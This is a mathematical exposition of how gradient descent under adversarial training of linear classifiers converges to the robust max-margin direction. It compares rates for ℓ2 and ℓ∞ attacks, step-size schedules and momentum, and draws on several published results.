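Clean training produces a classifier with an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 0.417 here. Below that radius, the clean and adversarial solutions both classify every training point's whole perturbation ball correctly, and both can drive the adversarial loss to zero, so only the implicit bias determines which one training converges to. A perturbation of size 0.45 can move $x_1$ to $(0.05,-0.2)$. The clean solution misclassifies this point, with a score of $0.5\cdot0.05-0.25\cdot0.2=-0.025$, and so does the classifier trained at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The classifier trained at any radius from 0.25 up to the threshold converges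 to $(1,0)$ and classifies the point correctly.

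## How fast gradient descent with a constant step gets there

When the attack radius and step size are fixed, the weights approach the robust max-margin direction $u_\varepsilon$ only logarithmically. We measure the error after $t$ steps as the distance between the normalised weights $w_t/\|w_t\|_2$ and $u_\varepsilon$, whose square is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. For $\ell_2$ attacks, choosing the radius to suit the planned number of steps $T$ reduces the error to about $1/\sqrt T$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent with large steps still converges to $u_\varepsilon$, but on some datasets no constant step size makes the loss small within the available number of steps.

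### Loss and direction at a fixed radius

Li and colleagues scale the inputs to $\ell_2$ norm at most 1, take a first step of size 1, and then use a small constant step $\eta$. They prove that the adversarial loss satisfies

$$L_\varepsilon(w_t)=O\!\left(\frac{\ln^2 t}{t\,\eta\,\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)^2}\right).$$

The proof compares the weights with a reference vector. With small enough steps, the loss never rises after the first step. Because the loss is also convex, after about $t$ steps it exceeds the loss of any fixed vector $w'$ by at most $\|w_1-w'\|_2^2/(2\eta t)$. Li and colleagues choose $w'=\frac{\ln t}{\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)}\,u_\varepsilon$, which gives every example a worst-case score of at least $\ln t$ and so has a loss of at most $1/t$. Its squared length is $\ln^2 t/\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)^2$, which accounts for the numerator and the margin in the bound.

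A dataset with one input coordinate and a single example $z=\gamma$ shows which parts of the bound are real. Write $a$ for the weight and $g=\gamma-\varepsilon$ for the gap between the margin and the radius. Each step adds $\eta g e^{-ga}$ to $a$. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the solution is

$$a(t)=\frac{\ln(1+\eta g^2 t)}{g},\qquad L_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{1+\eta g^2 t}.$$

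The $\ln^2 t$ factor comes from the proof technique and does not appear here, but the factor $1/g^2$ remains. So when the radius is 90% of the threshold, the adversarial loss is eventually 100 times the loss that clean training reaches in the same number of steps.

To get from the loss to the direction, recall that the worst-case margin of the normalised weights comes within a constant over $\|w_t\|_2$ of its maximum, $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)$. Call the shortfall $\Delta$, and write $\gamma_{2,p}$ for the maximum. The worst-case margin is a concave function of the weights, so the average of $w_t/\|w_t\|_2$ and $u_\varepsilon$ has a worst-case score of at least $\gamma_{2,p}-\Delta/2$ on every example. The length of this average is $\sqrt{(1+\cos)/2}$, and no vector of that length can score more than $\gamma_{2,p}\sqrt{(1+\cos)/2}$ on every example. Combining the two inequalities gives

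$$1-\cos\ \le\ \frac{2\Delta}{\gamma_{2,p}}.$$

The length of the weights grows at least in proportion to $\ln t$, so this agrees with the rate that Li and colleagues state for general $\ell_p$ attacks, $1-\cos=O(\ln n/\ln t)$ for $n$ training examples. The corresponding bound on the distance between the directions is of order $\sqrt{\ln n/\ln t}$. Halving this bound requires raising the number of steps to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. An argument that uses only the margin can't avoid the square root, because the margin barely changes under small rotations. With a single example and $\ell_2$ attacks, for instance, the margin falls with the square of the angle.

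### How an ℓ2 attack speeds up training

Applying the product rule to $L_\varepsilon(w)=e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_2}L_0(w)$, where $L_0$ is the clean loss, gives the direction of each step under an $\ell_2$ attack:

$$-\nabla L_\varepsilon(w)=e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_2}\Big(-\nabla L_0(w)-\varepsilon L_0(w)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big).$$

The first term is the clean step multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the weights. The second term shortens the weights without turning them. The clean gradient shrinks like $e^{-\gamma_2\|w\|_2}$, but the attack cancels most of this decay, so the step shrinks only like $e^{-(\gamma_2-\varepsilon)\|w\|_2}$.

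The pull towards the origin doesn't change the direction by itself, so the error shrinks as the weights grow longer, provided the part of the weights perpendicular to the limit stays bounded. Li and colleagues prove that it does, using a number $\alpha$ computed from the support vectors of the clean data. Each unit vector perpendicular to the limit has a largest inner product with a support vector, and $\alpha$ is the smallest of these values over all such unit vectors. If $\alpha$ is positive, moving the weights sideways by a distance $r$ lowers the score of some support vector by at least $\alpha r$. The loss on that example grows exponentially with $r$, and its gradient pushes the weights back. The length of the perpendicular part therefore never exceeds a constant $K$ of order $(1+\ln n)/\alpha$. The pull towards the origin shortens this part too, so it doesn't weaken the bound. Ji and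 Telgarsky proved that $\alpha$ is positive with probability 1 when the data come from a continuous distribution.

The one-example formula shows how much the radius matters. The table uses $\gamma=1$, $\eta=1$ and a million steps. Its last column roughly estimates the direction error in higher dimensions by dividing a perpendicular part of length 1 by the weight length.

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Weight length | Adversarial loss | Clean loss | Direction error |
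|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 24.9 | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-11}$ | 0.040 |
| 0.95 | 156 | $4\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-68}$ | 0.006 |
| 0.998 | 805 | 0.2 | $10^{-349}$ | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 0.99 | $10^{-43}$ | 0.010 |

For any fixed radius, the weight length still grows logarithmically and is eventually about $\ln t/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. A radius of $0.95\gamma$ eventually makes the weights 20 times longer than clean training does, which divides the error by 20. Clean training would need $t^{20}$ steps to reach the error that adversarial training reaches in $t$ steps.

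The rate changes only if the radius moves towards the threshold as the planned run gets longer. In the formula, the best gap for a run of $T$ steps is about $2/\sqrt{\eta T}$, which gives weights of length about $0.8\sqrt{\eta T}$. A larger gap makes the gradient negligible too early. With a smaller gap, as in the last row of the table, the steps are too short, because each adds at most $\eta g$ to the weight. The radius also has to stay below $\gamma$.

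Li and colleagues prove the general version. They set the gap $\gamma_2-\varepsilon$ to about $\sqrt{n^{1+1/\alpha}/(\eta T)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and obtain weights of length about $\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The direction error is then about $1/\sqrt T$, and the clean loss is at most of order $\exp(-\mu\sqrt T/\ln T)$ for a constant $\mu$, compared with $1/T$ for clean training. In their analysis, reaching a direction error of $\delta$ takes about $n^{1+1/\alpha}\delta^{-2}$ steps with adversarial training and about $n\,e^{1/\delta}$ with clean training. Ignoring the dependence on $n$, an error of 0.05 takes 400 steps with adversarial training and almost 500 million with clean training.

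The printed theorem needs two corrections. The gap contains $\ln T$ in the theorem but $\ln^2 T$ in its proof, and either choice makes the lower bound on the weight length zero or negative. Multiplying the $\ln^2 T$ version by a large enough constant fixes this without changing the rate. The theorem also states the $1/\sqrt T$ rate for $1-\cos$, which would allow a distance as large as $T^{-1/4}$. The argument gives a stronger bound, because a bounded perpendicular part makes the distance itself about $1/\sqrt T$ and $1-\cos$ about $1/T$. The step count of $\delta^{-2}$ agrees with this stronger bound.

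The speed-up also requires knowing $\gamma_2$ almost exactly before training, but $\gamma_2$ is the margin of the classifier that training is meant to find. The factor $n^{1/\alpha}$ can be very large when $\alpha$ is small. With 100 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, it is $10^{20}$. The adversarial loss doesn't improve faster either. At the tuned radius, the bound on it no longer shrinks as $T$ grows, and in the one-example formula the loss ends at about 0.2 however long training runs. The clean loss and the direction do improve quickly, but clean training converges to the same direction anyway.

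Li and colleagues ran a numerical test on their four-point dataset, whose $\ell_2$ threshold is 1. They ran 25,000 steps each of clean training with step size 1 and adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.95$ and step size 0.1. Despite its smaller step size, the adversarial run had a much lower clean loss, much longer weights and a smaller direction error. The one-example formula gives weight lengths of about 40 for the adversarial run and 10 for the clean run. Because the radius was fixed, the experiment supports the constant-factor gain rather than the $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

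Li and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to separate handwritten 2s from 9s, using $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 2.8 and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.1. Adversarial training lowered the loss on the clean training images faster than clean training did, most clearly in the narrowest networks. They attribute the smaller advantage in wide networks to larger margins at the hidden layer, which would require a larger attack radius. This explanation fits the theory for linear models, but that theory doesn't cover networks or approximate attacks.

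### Any constant step reaches the limit under ℓ∞ attacks

The bound on the loss for general $\ell_p$ attacks contains $1/\eta$, and the step size that Li and colleagues permit falls exponentially with $\sqrt d$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 input coordinates, the factor $e^{-\varepsilon\sqrt d}$ alone is about 0.00005. Feng and Paudice, whose theorem for $\ell_\infty$ attacks allows any constant step, also prove a rate. The direction error satisfies

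$$\Big\|\frac{w_t}{\|w_t\|_2}-u_\varepsilon\Big\|_2=O\!\left(\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}\right)$$

when training starts from zero weights. This is faster than the earlier rate of $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$, although the difference is modest at realistic run lengths. Without constants, the two expressions are 0.19 and 0.27 after a million steps, and 0.12 and 0.19 after a trillion.

The usual proof for small step sizes relies on the loss falling at every iteration, but large step sizes can make it rise. Feng and Paudice instead split $w_t$ into a component $v_t$ along $u_\varepsilon$ and a perpendicular remainder $r_t$, and bound each. The direction error is at most $2\|r_t\|_2/v_t$. Let $\gamma$ be the robust margin $\gamma_{2,\infty}(\varepsilon)$ and $N$ the number of examples. The logistic loss gives example $i$ a weight $\lambda_i=1/(1+e^{m_i})$ in the gradient, where $m_i$ is its worst-case score.

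1. The component along the limit grows at least like a logarithm. Every perturbed example has a component of at least $\gamma$ along $u_\varepsilon$, so each step raises $v_t$ by at least $\eta\gamma\sum_i\lambda_i$. Some support vector gets no help from the remainder $r_t$, so its worst-case score is at most $\gamma v_t$ and its weight is at least $\tfrac12e^{-\gamma v_t}$. It follows that $e^{\gamma v_t}$ rises by at least $\eta\gamma^2/2$ per step, and $v_t\ge\frac1\gamma\ln(1+\tfrac12\eta\gamma^2t)$. No upper limit on $\eta$ enters this calculation.

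2. A moving comparison point controls the remainder. Let $\tilde w_t$ be the vector along $u_\varepsilon$ whose length equals the lower bound just given. By convexity, each step increases the squared distance from $w_t$ to this point by at most $2\eta\,(L_\varepsilon(\tilde w_t)-L_\varepsilon(w_t))$ plus the squared length of the step. The losses of the comparison points add up to order $\ln t$, because the loss at step $t$ is at most of order $N/t$. The squared step lengths add up to at most a constant times $v_t$, because any step that moves the weights far also moves them far along $u_\varepsilon$. Together these give $\|r_t\|_2=O(\sqrt{\ln t})$, which already recovers the rate of Li and colleagues for every constant step.

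3. This first estimate implies a sharper one for the steps. It makes the loss at most of order $t^{-3/4}$, so the squared step lengths are of order $t^{-3/2}$ and their sum over the whole run is finite.

4. A better comparison point includes a perpendicular part $q_T$. For large $v_t$, the loss on the support vectors is about $e^{-\gamma v_t}F(r_t)$, where $F$ is a sum of exponentials that depends only on the remainder. The function $F$ may approach its lowest value only as the remainder goes to infinity. But a vector of length about $\ln(1/\tau)$ comes within $\tau$ of that value, since exponentials decay fast. Setting $\tau=1/\ln T$ gives a comparison vector of length about $\ln\ln T$.

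5. The excess loss of the new comparison point at step $t$ is at most about $\frac1t\cdot\frac1{\ln T}$. Added up to step $T$, this is a constant, because $\sum_{t\le T}1/t$ is about $\ln T$. The sum starts not at step 1 but at about step $e^{(\ln\ln T)^2}$, which is roughly 1,000 for a run of a million. By then the remainder has length at most of order $\ln\ln T$, from part 2, and it can't move much further from $q_T$ afterwards. Hence $\|r_T\|_2=O(\ln\ln T)$.

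The worst-case scores are then at least $\ln t$ minus a multiple of $\ln\ln t$, so the adversarial loss falls like $1/t$ up to logarithmic factors. For clean training, Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 that any constant step preserves the implicit bias, but their proof needed extra assumptions on the rank of the data. Such assumptions are unnecessary if the comparison points are chosen to follow the adversarial dynamics.

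The constants in the proof are very large because they contain an exponential whose exponent grows at least like $\eta d^2$. In the earlier proof, the step size depended exponentially on dimension. Here the constant does, and the dependence is stronger. The theorem establishes where the weights end up for any step size, but not how many steps pass before the logarithmic rate describes the run.

### A dataset that attains the slow rate

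Feng and Paudice show that the extra factor $\ln\ln t$ is sometimes part of the true rate, not just an artefact of the proof. They use the two-point dataset from the previous section, $x_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, at $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, where the limit is $(1,0)$. Both weights stay positive after the first step, as they do at smaller radii, so the attack shifts the points to $(\tfrac14,0)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ at every later step. With weights $(a,b)$, the worst-case scores are $a/4$ and $(a+b)/4$. The shifted $x_1$ increases only the first weight, while the shifted $x_2$ increases both equally.

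Once the scores are large, the steps are approximately

$$\dot a=\frac\eta4\big(e^{-a/4}+e^{-(a+b)/4}\big),\qquad \dot b=\frac\eta4\,e^{-(a+b)/4}.$$

As $b$ grows, the second exponential becomes negligible next to the first. Then $e^{a/4}$ grows at the constant rate $\eta/16$, so $a=4\ln t$ plus a bounded term. Substituting this into the second equation gives $\dot b\approx\frac4t\,e^{-b/4}$. Hence $e^{b/4}$ grows at rate $1/t$ and equals $\ln t$ up to constants, so $b=4\ln\ln t$ plus a bounded term. The ratio $b/a$, and hence the direction error, is asymptotically $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. The step size affects only the bounded terms.

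The second weight $b$ never stops growing because $x_2$ always pushes it up and nothing pushes it down, though the push weakens as $b$ grows. This can also happen in clean training, where the shifted pair would be one of the exceptional datasets for which Soudry and colleagues allow a remainder as large as $\ln\ln t$.

The radius $\tfrac14$ is a boundary case even for these two points. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the second weight settles at about 5.5, as the earlier analysis showed, while the first grows like $5\ln t$, so the error is about $1.1/\ln t$, without the extra factor. At radii between 0 and $\tfrac14$, $x_1$ alone has the lowest worst-case score, and the perpendicular part is bounded too. The rate of Feng and Paudice is therefore the best possible over all datasets and radii, but for these two points the error is of order $1/\ln t$ at every radius below the threshold except $\tfrac14$.

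### When no constant step is fast

In clean logistic regression, large steps can make training faster. Wu and colleagues (2024), whose result Feng and Paudice restate, showed that with any constant step the loss may rise and fall at first but decreases at every step after some transition time. If the number of steps $T$ is known and large enough, a step size proportional to $T$ brings the loss to about $1/T^2$, compared with about $1/T$ for small constant steps. The one-example formula suggests why. At $\varepsilon=0$ the loss is about $1/(\eta\gamma^2t)$, so a step size that grows with $T$ contributes a second factor of $1/T$, provided the unstable phase ends in time.

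Feng and Paudice prove that neither property carries over to $\ell_\infty$ attacks in general. For any radius $0<\varepsilon<2$ and any number of steps $T>64/\varepsilon$, they construct a robustly separable dataset with two properties:

- At step $T$, the adversarial loss is above a positive constant that depends only on $\varepsilon$, whatever the step size.
- If training continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often.

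The dataset contains a single example, with label $+1$:

$$x=\big(2,\ \tfrac1q,\ \ldots,\ \tfrac1q\big),\qquad q=4T^2,\quad\text{with } q^2 \text{ copies of } \tfrac1q.$$

Its $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt5$ for every $T$. The small coordinates are below the attack radius, so an attacker can reverse the sign of each one. The robust max-margin direction is therefore $(1,0,\ldots,0)$, with a robust margin of $2-\varepsilon$.

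Gradient descent can't avoid changing the weights on the small coordinates. Suppose $\varepsilon=1$, $T=100$ and $\eta=1$, so $q=40{,}000$ and there are 1.6 billion small coordinates. The first step uses the clean example and sets each small weight to 0.0000125. The attacker then gains this amount on every small coordinate, and the loss jumps from 0.69 to about 20,000. At the next step, the attack pushes every small weight down by almost 1, to below zero, and the loss rises to about 1.6 billion. The following step brings the small weights back to just above zero, and the loss drops to about 100,000. Meanwhile, the first weight grows by only 1 per step.

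Smaller steps shrink the swings, but they also slow the growth of the first weight. If $D$ is the number of small coordinates and $\lambda$ the example's weight in the gradient, a swing away from zero lowers the worst-case score by about $\eta\lambda\varepsilon^2D$, while the growth of the first weight raises it by $\eta\lambda(2-\varepsilon)^2$ per step. By a rough count, the loss therefore takes about $\varepsilon^2D/(2-\varepsilon)^2$ steps to become small, whatever the step size. With a large step, the first weight takes that long to make up for the drop in score from the swings, and with a step small enough to make the swings harmless, it grows so slowly that it takes equally long.

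The same comparison explains why the loss never settles into a steady decrease. The loss added by overshooting and the gain are both proportional to $\eta\lambda$, so their ratio stays the same however small the loss becomes. In clean training the loss is smooth, so the amount added by overshooting is proportional to the square of the step length and becomes negligible once the gradient is small. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero, so the added loss is proportional to the step length itself. Feng and Paudice add that the increases occur between points where the loss is differentiable, so they don't depend on how the algorithm treats a weight that is exactly zero.

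The constant in the theorem is small for the shortest permitted runs. For small steps, the proof gives a loss above $\ln(1+\varepsilon/192)$, which is about 0.005 at $\varepsilon=1$. The same calculation gives a much stronger bound for longer runs. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the loss is above 0.66, just below the zero vector's loss of 0.69 before training.

The required dimension is $16T^4+1$, and $T$ must exceed $64/\varepsilon$, which is more than 32. The smallest example therefore has about 19 million coordinates, far more than any ordinary dataset. The rough count above suggests that far fewer would be enough to delay training for a given number of steps. The delay depends on the combined effect of many coordinates that are individually too small to survive the attack.

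The negative theorem doesn't contradict the $1/t$ rate from the previous result. That rate holds for one dataset as training continues, with a constant that depends on the dataset. In the negative theorem, the dataset depends on the number of steps, so a longer run uses a new dataset with more coordinates and a larger constant. If training on the dataset built for $T=100$ continues long enough, its loss falls like $1/t$ up to logarithmic factors, with occasional increases. But no single constant works for every dataset, even though all of these examples have the same norm and the same robust margin.

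Li and colleagues' bound rules out this failure for $\ell_2$ attacks. Neither the permitted step size nor the bound on the loss contains the dimension, so for inputs of norm at most 1, the gap $\gamma_2-\varepsilon$ and the threshold $\gamma_2$ determine how many steps suffice. The norm $\|w\|_2$ has a kink only at the origin, and the weights never return there after the first step.

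## Faster schedules, momentum and other update rules

The rates given so far are for gradient descent with a constant step size. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) studies a more general procedure that keeps every adversarial example it generates and passes the growing set to an update rule in each round. Each perturbation has $\ell_2$ norm at most $\varepsilon<\gamma_2$, so the maximum-margin classifier always classifies the whole set correctly, with a margin of at least $\gamma_2-\varepsilon$. How quickly the procedure finds a large-margin classifier depends heavily on the update rule.

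### Refitting can take exponentially many rounds

Suppose the update rule can return any linear classifier that fits the accumulated examples perfectly. It can then keep returning classifiers with a small margin $\beta<\varepsilon$ for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension. Charles and colleagues give an example with only two training points, $(\gamma,0,\ldots,0)$ with label $+1$ and its reflection with label $-1$.

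Take unit weight vectors whose first coordinate is $\beta/\gamma$. Each has margin $\beta$ on the two points, and the rest of its length lies in directions that are irrelevant to the labels. When the attacker responds to an earlier classifier $w_i$, it moves the positive point to $x-\varepsilon w_i$. A later classifier $w_t$ gives this copy the score

$$\langle w_t,x-\varepsilon w_i\rangle=\beta-\varepsilon\langle w_t,w_i\rangle,$$

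which is positive whenever $\langle w_t,w_i\rangle<\beta/\varepsilon$. With $\beta=\varepsilon/2$, the new classifier only has to form an angle of more than 60 degrees with every earlier one. High-dimensional space has room for a huge number of such vectors, which mathematicians call a spherical code. If $\varepsilon=\gamma/2$ and the irrelevant part has 1,000 dimensions, a random choice already gives more than $10^{23}$ of them. The routine could fit all the data perfectly for that many rounds without its margin ever exceeding a quarter of the maximum.

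This is a worst case, in which the routine reaches a poor solution among those that fit the data perfectly. A single gradient step from zero on the same two points gives exactly the maximum-margin direction. The example shows that fitting adversarial examples doesn't by itself produce a large margin quickly, so it matters which solution the update rule selects.

### Gradient steps reach the training radius quickly

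The polynomial bound comes from an old argument about the perceptron, an algorithm that updates a linear classifier only when it makes a mistake. In the adversarial version, the classifier picks an example and does nothing if its worst-case score is positive. Otherwise it adds the perturbed example $z_i-\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$ to the weights. For inputs of norm at most 1, two quantities then grow at different speeds:

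- Each update raises the component of $w$ along the maximum-margin direction by at least $\gamma_2-\varepsilon$, so after $T$ updates the length of $w$ is at least $T(\gamma_2-\varepsilon)$.
- Each update raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$, because the perturbed example had a score of zero or less. So the length is at most $\sqrt T(1+\varepsilon)$.

Both can hold only while $T\le\big(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma_2-\varepsilon}\big)^2$. For $\gamma_2=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, this allows at most 25 updates, regardless of the number of examples or dimensions. Once the updates stop, every example has a positive worst-case score, so the margin is at least $\varepsilon$.

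For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, bound the adversarial loss by a multiple of $\ln^2t/t$. Once the average loss falls below $(\ln2)/n$, every example's loss is below $\ln 2$, the loss at score zero, so the margin has reached $\varepsilon$. This takes $n/(\eta(\gamma_2-\varepsilon)^2)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. But when the gap $\gamma_2-\varepsilon$ is small, the step size their theorem permits shrinks in proportion to it, so the number of steps grows at a rate closer to the inverse cube of the gap. Stochastic gradient descent, which perturbs one random example per step, has a similar polynomial guarantee, which holds with high probability for the average of its weights over the run.

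Clean training can be much slower than adversarial training. Suppose the only example is $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and training starts from the badly chosen weights $(0,c)$. Clean gradient descent never changes the second weight, so the margin improves only as the first weight grows, which it does logarithmically. The printed theorem gives a lower bound of $e^{c/(1-\varepsilon)}$ steps to reach margin $\varepsilon$, but the last inequality in its proof is invalid. The preceding lines give about $e^{\varepsilon c/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}$ steps, which is still exponential in $c$. For $c=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, clean training with step size 1 takes about 320 steps, while the printed bound is almost 500 million. Adversarial training from the same start takes six steps, because the attack shrinks the useless second weight while the example raises the first.

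The experiments used two small datasets: 102 synthetic points in the plane with $\gamma_2=1$, and two species from the Iris flower data with $\gamma_2\approx1.22$. On the synthetic data, training started from a weight vector perpendicular to the best one. The perturbation radii $\varepsilon$ were 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each with its own tuned constant step size. On both datasets, adversarial training reached a margin of $\varepsilon$ quickly and then slowed down, while clean training generally took much longer to reach the same margins. Adversarial training also lowered the clean loss faster, although it does not optimise that loss. The results agree with the theory for gradient steps, but the data have too few dimensions to test the exponential case.

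The slowdown after margin $\varepsilon$ is the logarithmic phase of the previous section, so the polynomial guarantee doesn't extend to the robust max-margin direction.

### Dividing the step by the loss

With the exponential loss, the gradient is the loss times a weighted average of the perturbed examples, so dividing the step size by the current loss cancels the factor that shrinks during training. In the one-example model with $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the weight reaches about 11 after a thousand steps of constant size 1. With steps of size $1/(2L)$, where $L$ is the current adversarial loss, the weight grows by 0.25 per step and reaches 250 after a thousand steps. A program can avoid numerical problems from the division by computing the weighted average directly.

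*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, which appeared in *Mathematical Programming* in 2025, proves how fast such schedules converge. Guanghui Wang and colleagues rewrite training as a repeated game. One player chooses a vector $s$, a second assigns weights $q_i$ to the examples, with $q_i\ge0$ and $\sum_iq_i=1$, and a further player for each example chooses its perturbation $\delta_i$. The first player wants to maximise, and all the others to minimise,

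$$G(s,q,\delta)=\sum_i q_i\langle s,z_i\rangle+\frac1n\sum_i y_i\langle s,\delta_i\rangle-\frac12\|s\|_2^2 .$$

Weighting the perturbations by the fixed $1/n$ instead of $q_i$ keeps the choices of $q$ and $\delta$ separate. Nothing is lost, because the worst perturbation moves every $z_i$ by the same vector. When the opponents reply optimally, the first player's payoff is the lowest worst-case score of $s$ minus $\frac12\|s\|_2^2$. This payoff is highest at $s = \gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)\,u_\varepsilon$, so solving the game gives the robust max-margin direction.

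### One round and the matching training step

The training weights $w_t$ are half the sum of the first player's choices so far. Round $t$ goes as follows:

1. The first player gives the best reply to the previous round, $s_t=\sum_i q_{t-1,i}(z_i+y_i\delta_{t-1,i})$. This is a weighted average of the previous perturbed examples. The training weights become $w_t=w_{t-1}+\frac12s_t$.
2. The second player chooses the $q$ that makes the total score so far as low as possible, with an entropy penalty for departing from equal weights. The solution is $q_{t,i}\propto\exp(-\langle w_t,z_i\rangle)$.
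3. Each perturbing player chooses the $\delta_{t,i}$ that lowers the total score of its example most. This is the exact worst-case attack on $w_t$.

The weight $q_{t,i}$ is example $i$'s share of the gradient of the adversarial loss, since the attack multiplies every term by the same factor. The next choice $s_{t+1}$ therefore equals the negative gradient divided by the loss, and the game exactly reproduces adversarial training with step size $1/(2L)$.

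An example uses the two points $(\frac12,\frac14)$ and $(\frac12,\frac12)$ and an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1. The first round starts from equal weights and clean points, so $s_1=(0.5,0.375)$ and $w_1=(0.25,0.1875)$. The scores are 0.172 and 0.219, so the lower-scoring point gets weight 0.512 and the other gets 0.488. The unit vector along $w_1$ is $(0.8,0.6)$, so the attack moves both points by $(-0.08,-0.06)$. Their weighted average is $s_2=(0.42,0.312)$, and $w_2=(0.46,0.344)$.

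### Why small regret means a large margin

A player's regret is its total loss over the game minus the loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Let $C_T$ be the sum of the first two players' regrets and the perturbing players' average regret, divided by the total weight of the rounds. Let $\bar s$ be the weighted average of the first player's choices, which has the same direction as the training weights, and let $m(s)$ be the payoff of $s$ against perfect replies.

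The first player's low regret means that its average payoff is at most its share of the regret below $m(s)$, for any fixed $s$. The opponents' low regret means that the same average payoff exceeds $m(\bar s)$ by at most their share. Together these give $m(s)-m(\bar s)\le C_T$ for every $s$. Comparing $\bar s$ with the vector of equal length along $u_\varepsilon$ cancels the quadratic terms and leaves

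$$\text{worst-case margin of }\frac{\bar s}{\|\bar s\|_2}\ \ge\ \gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)-\frac{C_T}{\|\bar s\|_2}.$$

The length of $\bar s$ never falls below a positive constant, because every perturbed example has a positive component along $u_\varepsilon$. So the margin error is proportional to the average regret.

The guarantee for the direction is weaker than the one for the margin. Near its maximum, $m$ falls off at least quadratically, so $\frac12\|\bar s-\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)u_\varepsilon\|_2^2\le C_T$. The bound on the distance between directions is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{C_T}$. Ignoring constants, a margin error of $10^{-4}$ guarantees only that the direction error is at most about $10^{-2}$.

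For $p$ in $(1,2]$, the total regret stays bounded. The perturbing players have no regret because they move after seeing the first player's choice. The first player's regret increases with every change in the example weights and the perturbations since the previous round. The second player's regret is at most $\log n$ minus a term that cancels the increase from the changing example weights, so only the increase from the changing perturbations remains. The training weights grow in proportion to $t$ while each step has bounded length, so their direction changes by about $1/t$ per round. An $\ell_p$ ball with $p\le2$ is curved enough that the worst perturbation then also moves by about $1/t$. The regret depends on the square of this change, and the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite. Dividing the bounded total by $T$ rounds gives a margin error of $O(\log n/T)$.

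### Momentum, conditions and dimension

Nesterov's acceleration, a form of momentum, improves this to $O(\log n/T^2)$ for the same attack norms. In the game, later rounds count for more, with weight $t/2$, and the opponents move first, on the guess that the first player will repeat its last choice. In training, the algorithm keeps a second vector $z_t$ that accumulates the gradients:

- It looks ahead to the point $\hat w_t=w_{t-1}+\frac{2}{t-1}z_{t-1}$ and computes the attack there.
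- It updates $z_t=z_{t-1}-\frac{t}{2L}\nabla L$, with the loss and gradient taken at $\hat w_t$ on the perturbed data.
- It sets $w_t=w_{t-1}+\frac{2}{t+1}z_t$.

(The printed algorithm computes the attack at $w_t$, which does not exist yet at that point. The proof uses $\hat w_t$.)

Momentum also gives a rate of $O(\log n/T)$ for finite $p$ above 2. On these $\ell_p$ balls, a small change in the weights can cause a large change in the worst perturbation. For $p=4$, the size of coordinate $j$ of the perturbation is proportional to the cube root of $|w_j|$, which is infinitely steep at zero. The proof therefore allows a constant error in each round instead of showing that the perturbations settle. These errors add up to a constant times $T$, but the total weight of the rounds grows like $T^2$, so the average error still falls like $1/T$. Without momentum, the total weight grows only like $T$,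 and the same argument gives no rate.

All these results assume the exponential loss, inputs of $\ell_2$ norm at most 1, and a limited attack radius. If $\gamma_p(u_0)$ is the $\ell_p$ margin of the clean solution, the plain schedule requires $\varepsilon<\frac12\gamma_p(u_0)$ and momentum requires $\varepsilon\le\frac13\gamma_p(u_0)$. At such radii, clean training would also eventually produce a classifier that withstands the attack on every training point. The limit seems to be an artifact of the proof, which measures progress along the clean direction $u_0$. Measuring it along $u_\varepsilon$ should cover every radius below $\gamma_p$, with a constant that worsens as the robust margin shrinks.

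For $p\le2$, the bound on the margin error contains a term of order $\varepsilon^2d^{2/p-1}/(p-1)^2$. This term does not depend on the dimension $d$ at $p=2$. As $p$ falls towards 1, its dependence on $d$ approaches linear and the factor $1/(p-1)^2$ diverges. At $p=1.5$ and $d=1{,}000$, the product of $d^{2/p-1}$ and $1/(p-1)^2$ is 40. For $p>2$, the corresponding term grows like $\varepsilon^2d^{1-2/p}$.

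The theorems don't cover $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and Feng and Paudice, whose 2026 results for that norm use only constant step sizes, state that the analysis does not extend to them. That may be too pessimistic for the version with momentum, because its proof for $p>2$ uses only the Euclidean size of the perturbation ball, which is also finite for $\ell_\infty$. A bound of order $(\log n+\varepsilon^2d)/T$ therefore seems provable, though it would be uninformative until $T$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2d$. This is consistent with Feng and Paudice's hard dataset, on which training with a constant step size takes about that many steps.

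### The rates side by side

The table gives orders of magnitude after $T$ steps and leaves out factors that depend on the margin, the radius and the dimension. "Over loss" means a step size inversely proportional to the current loss.

| Training | Attack norm | Step rule | Margin error | Direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | constant | $\log n/\log T$ | $1/\log T$ |
| Clean | none | over loss | $\log n/T$ | $\sqrt{\log n/T}$ |
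| Clean | none | over loss, momentum | $\log n/T^2$ | $\sqrt{\log n}/T$ |
| Adversarial | $1<p<\infty$ | small constant | $\log n/\log T$ | $\sqrt{\log n/\log T}$ |
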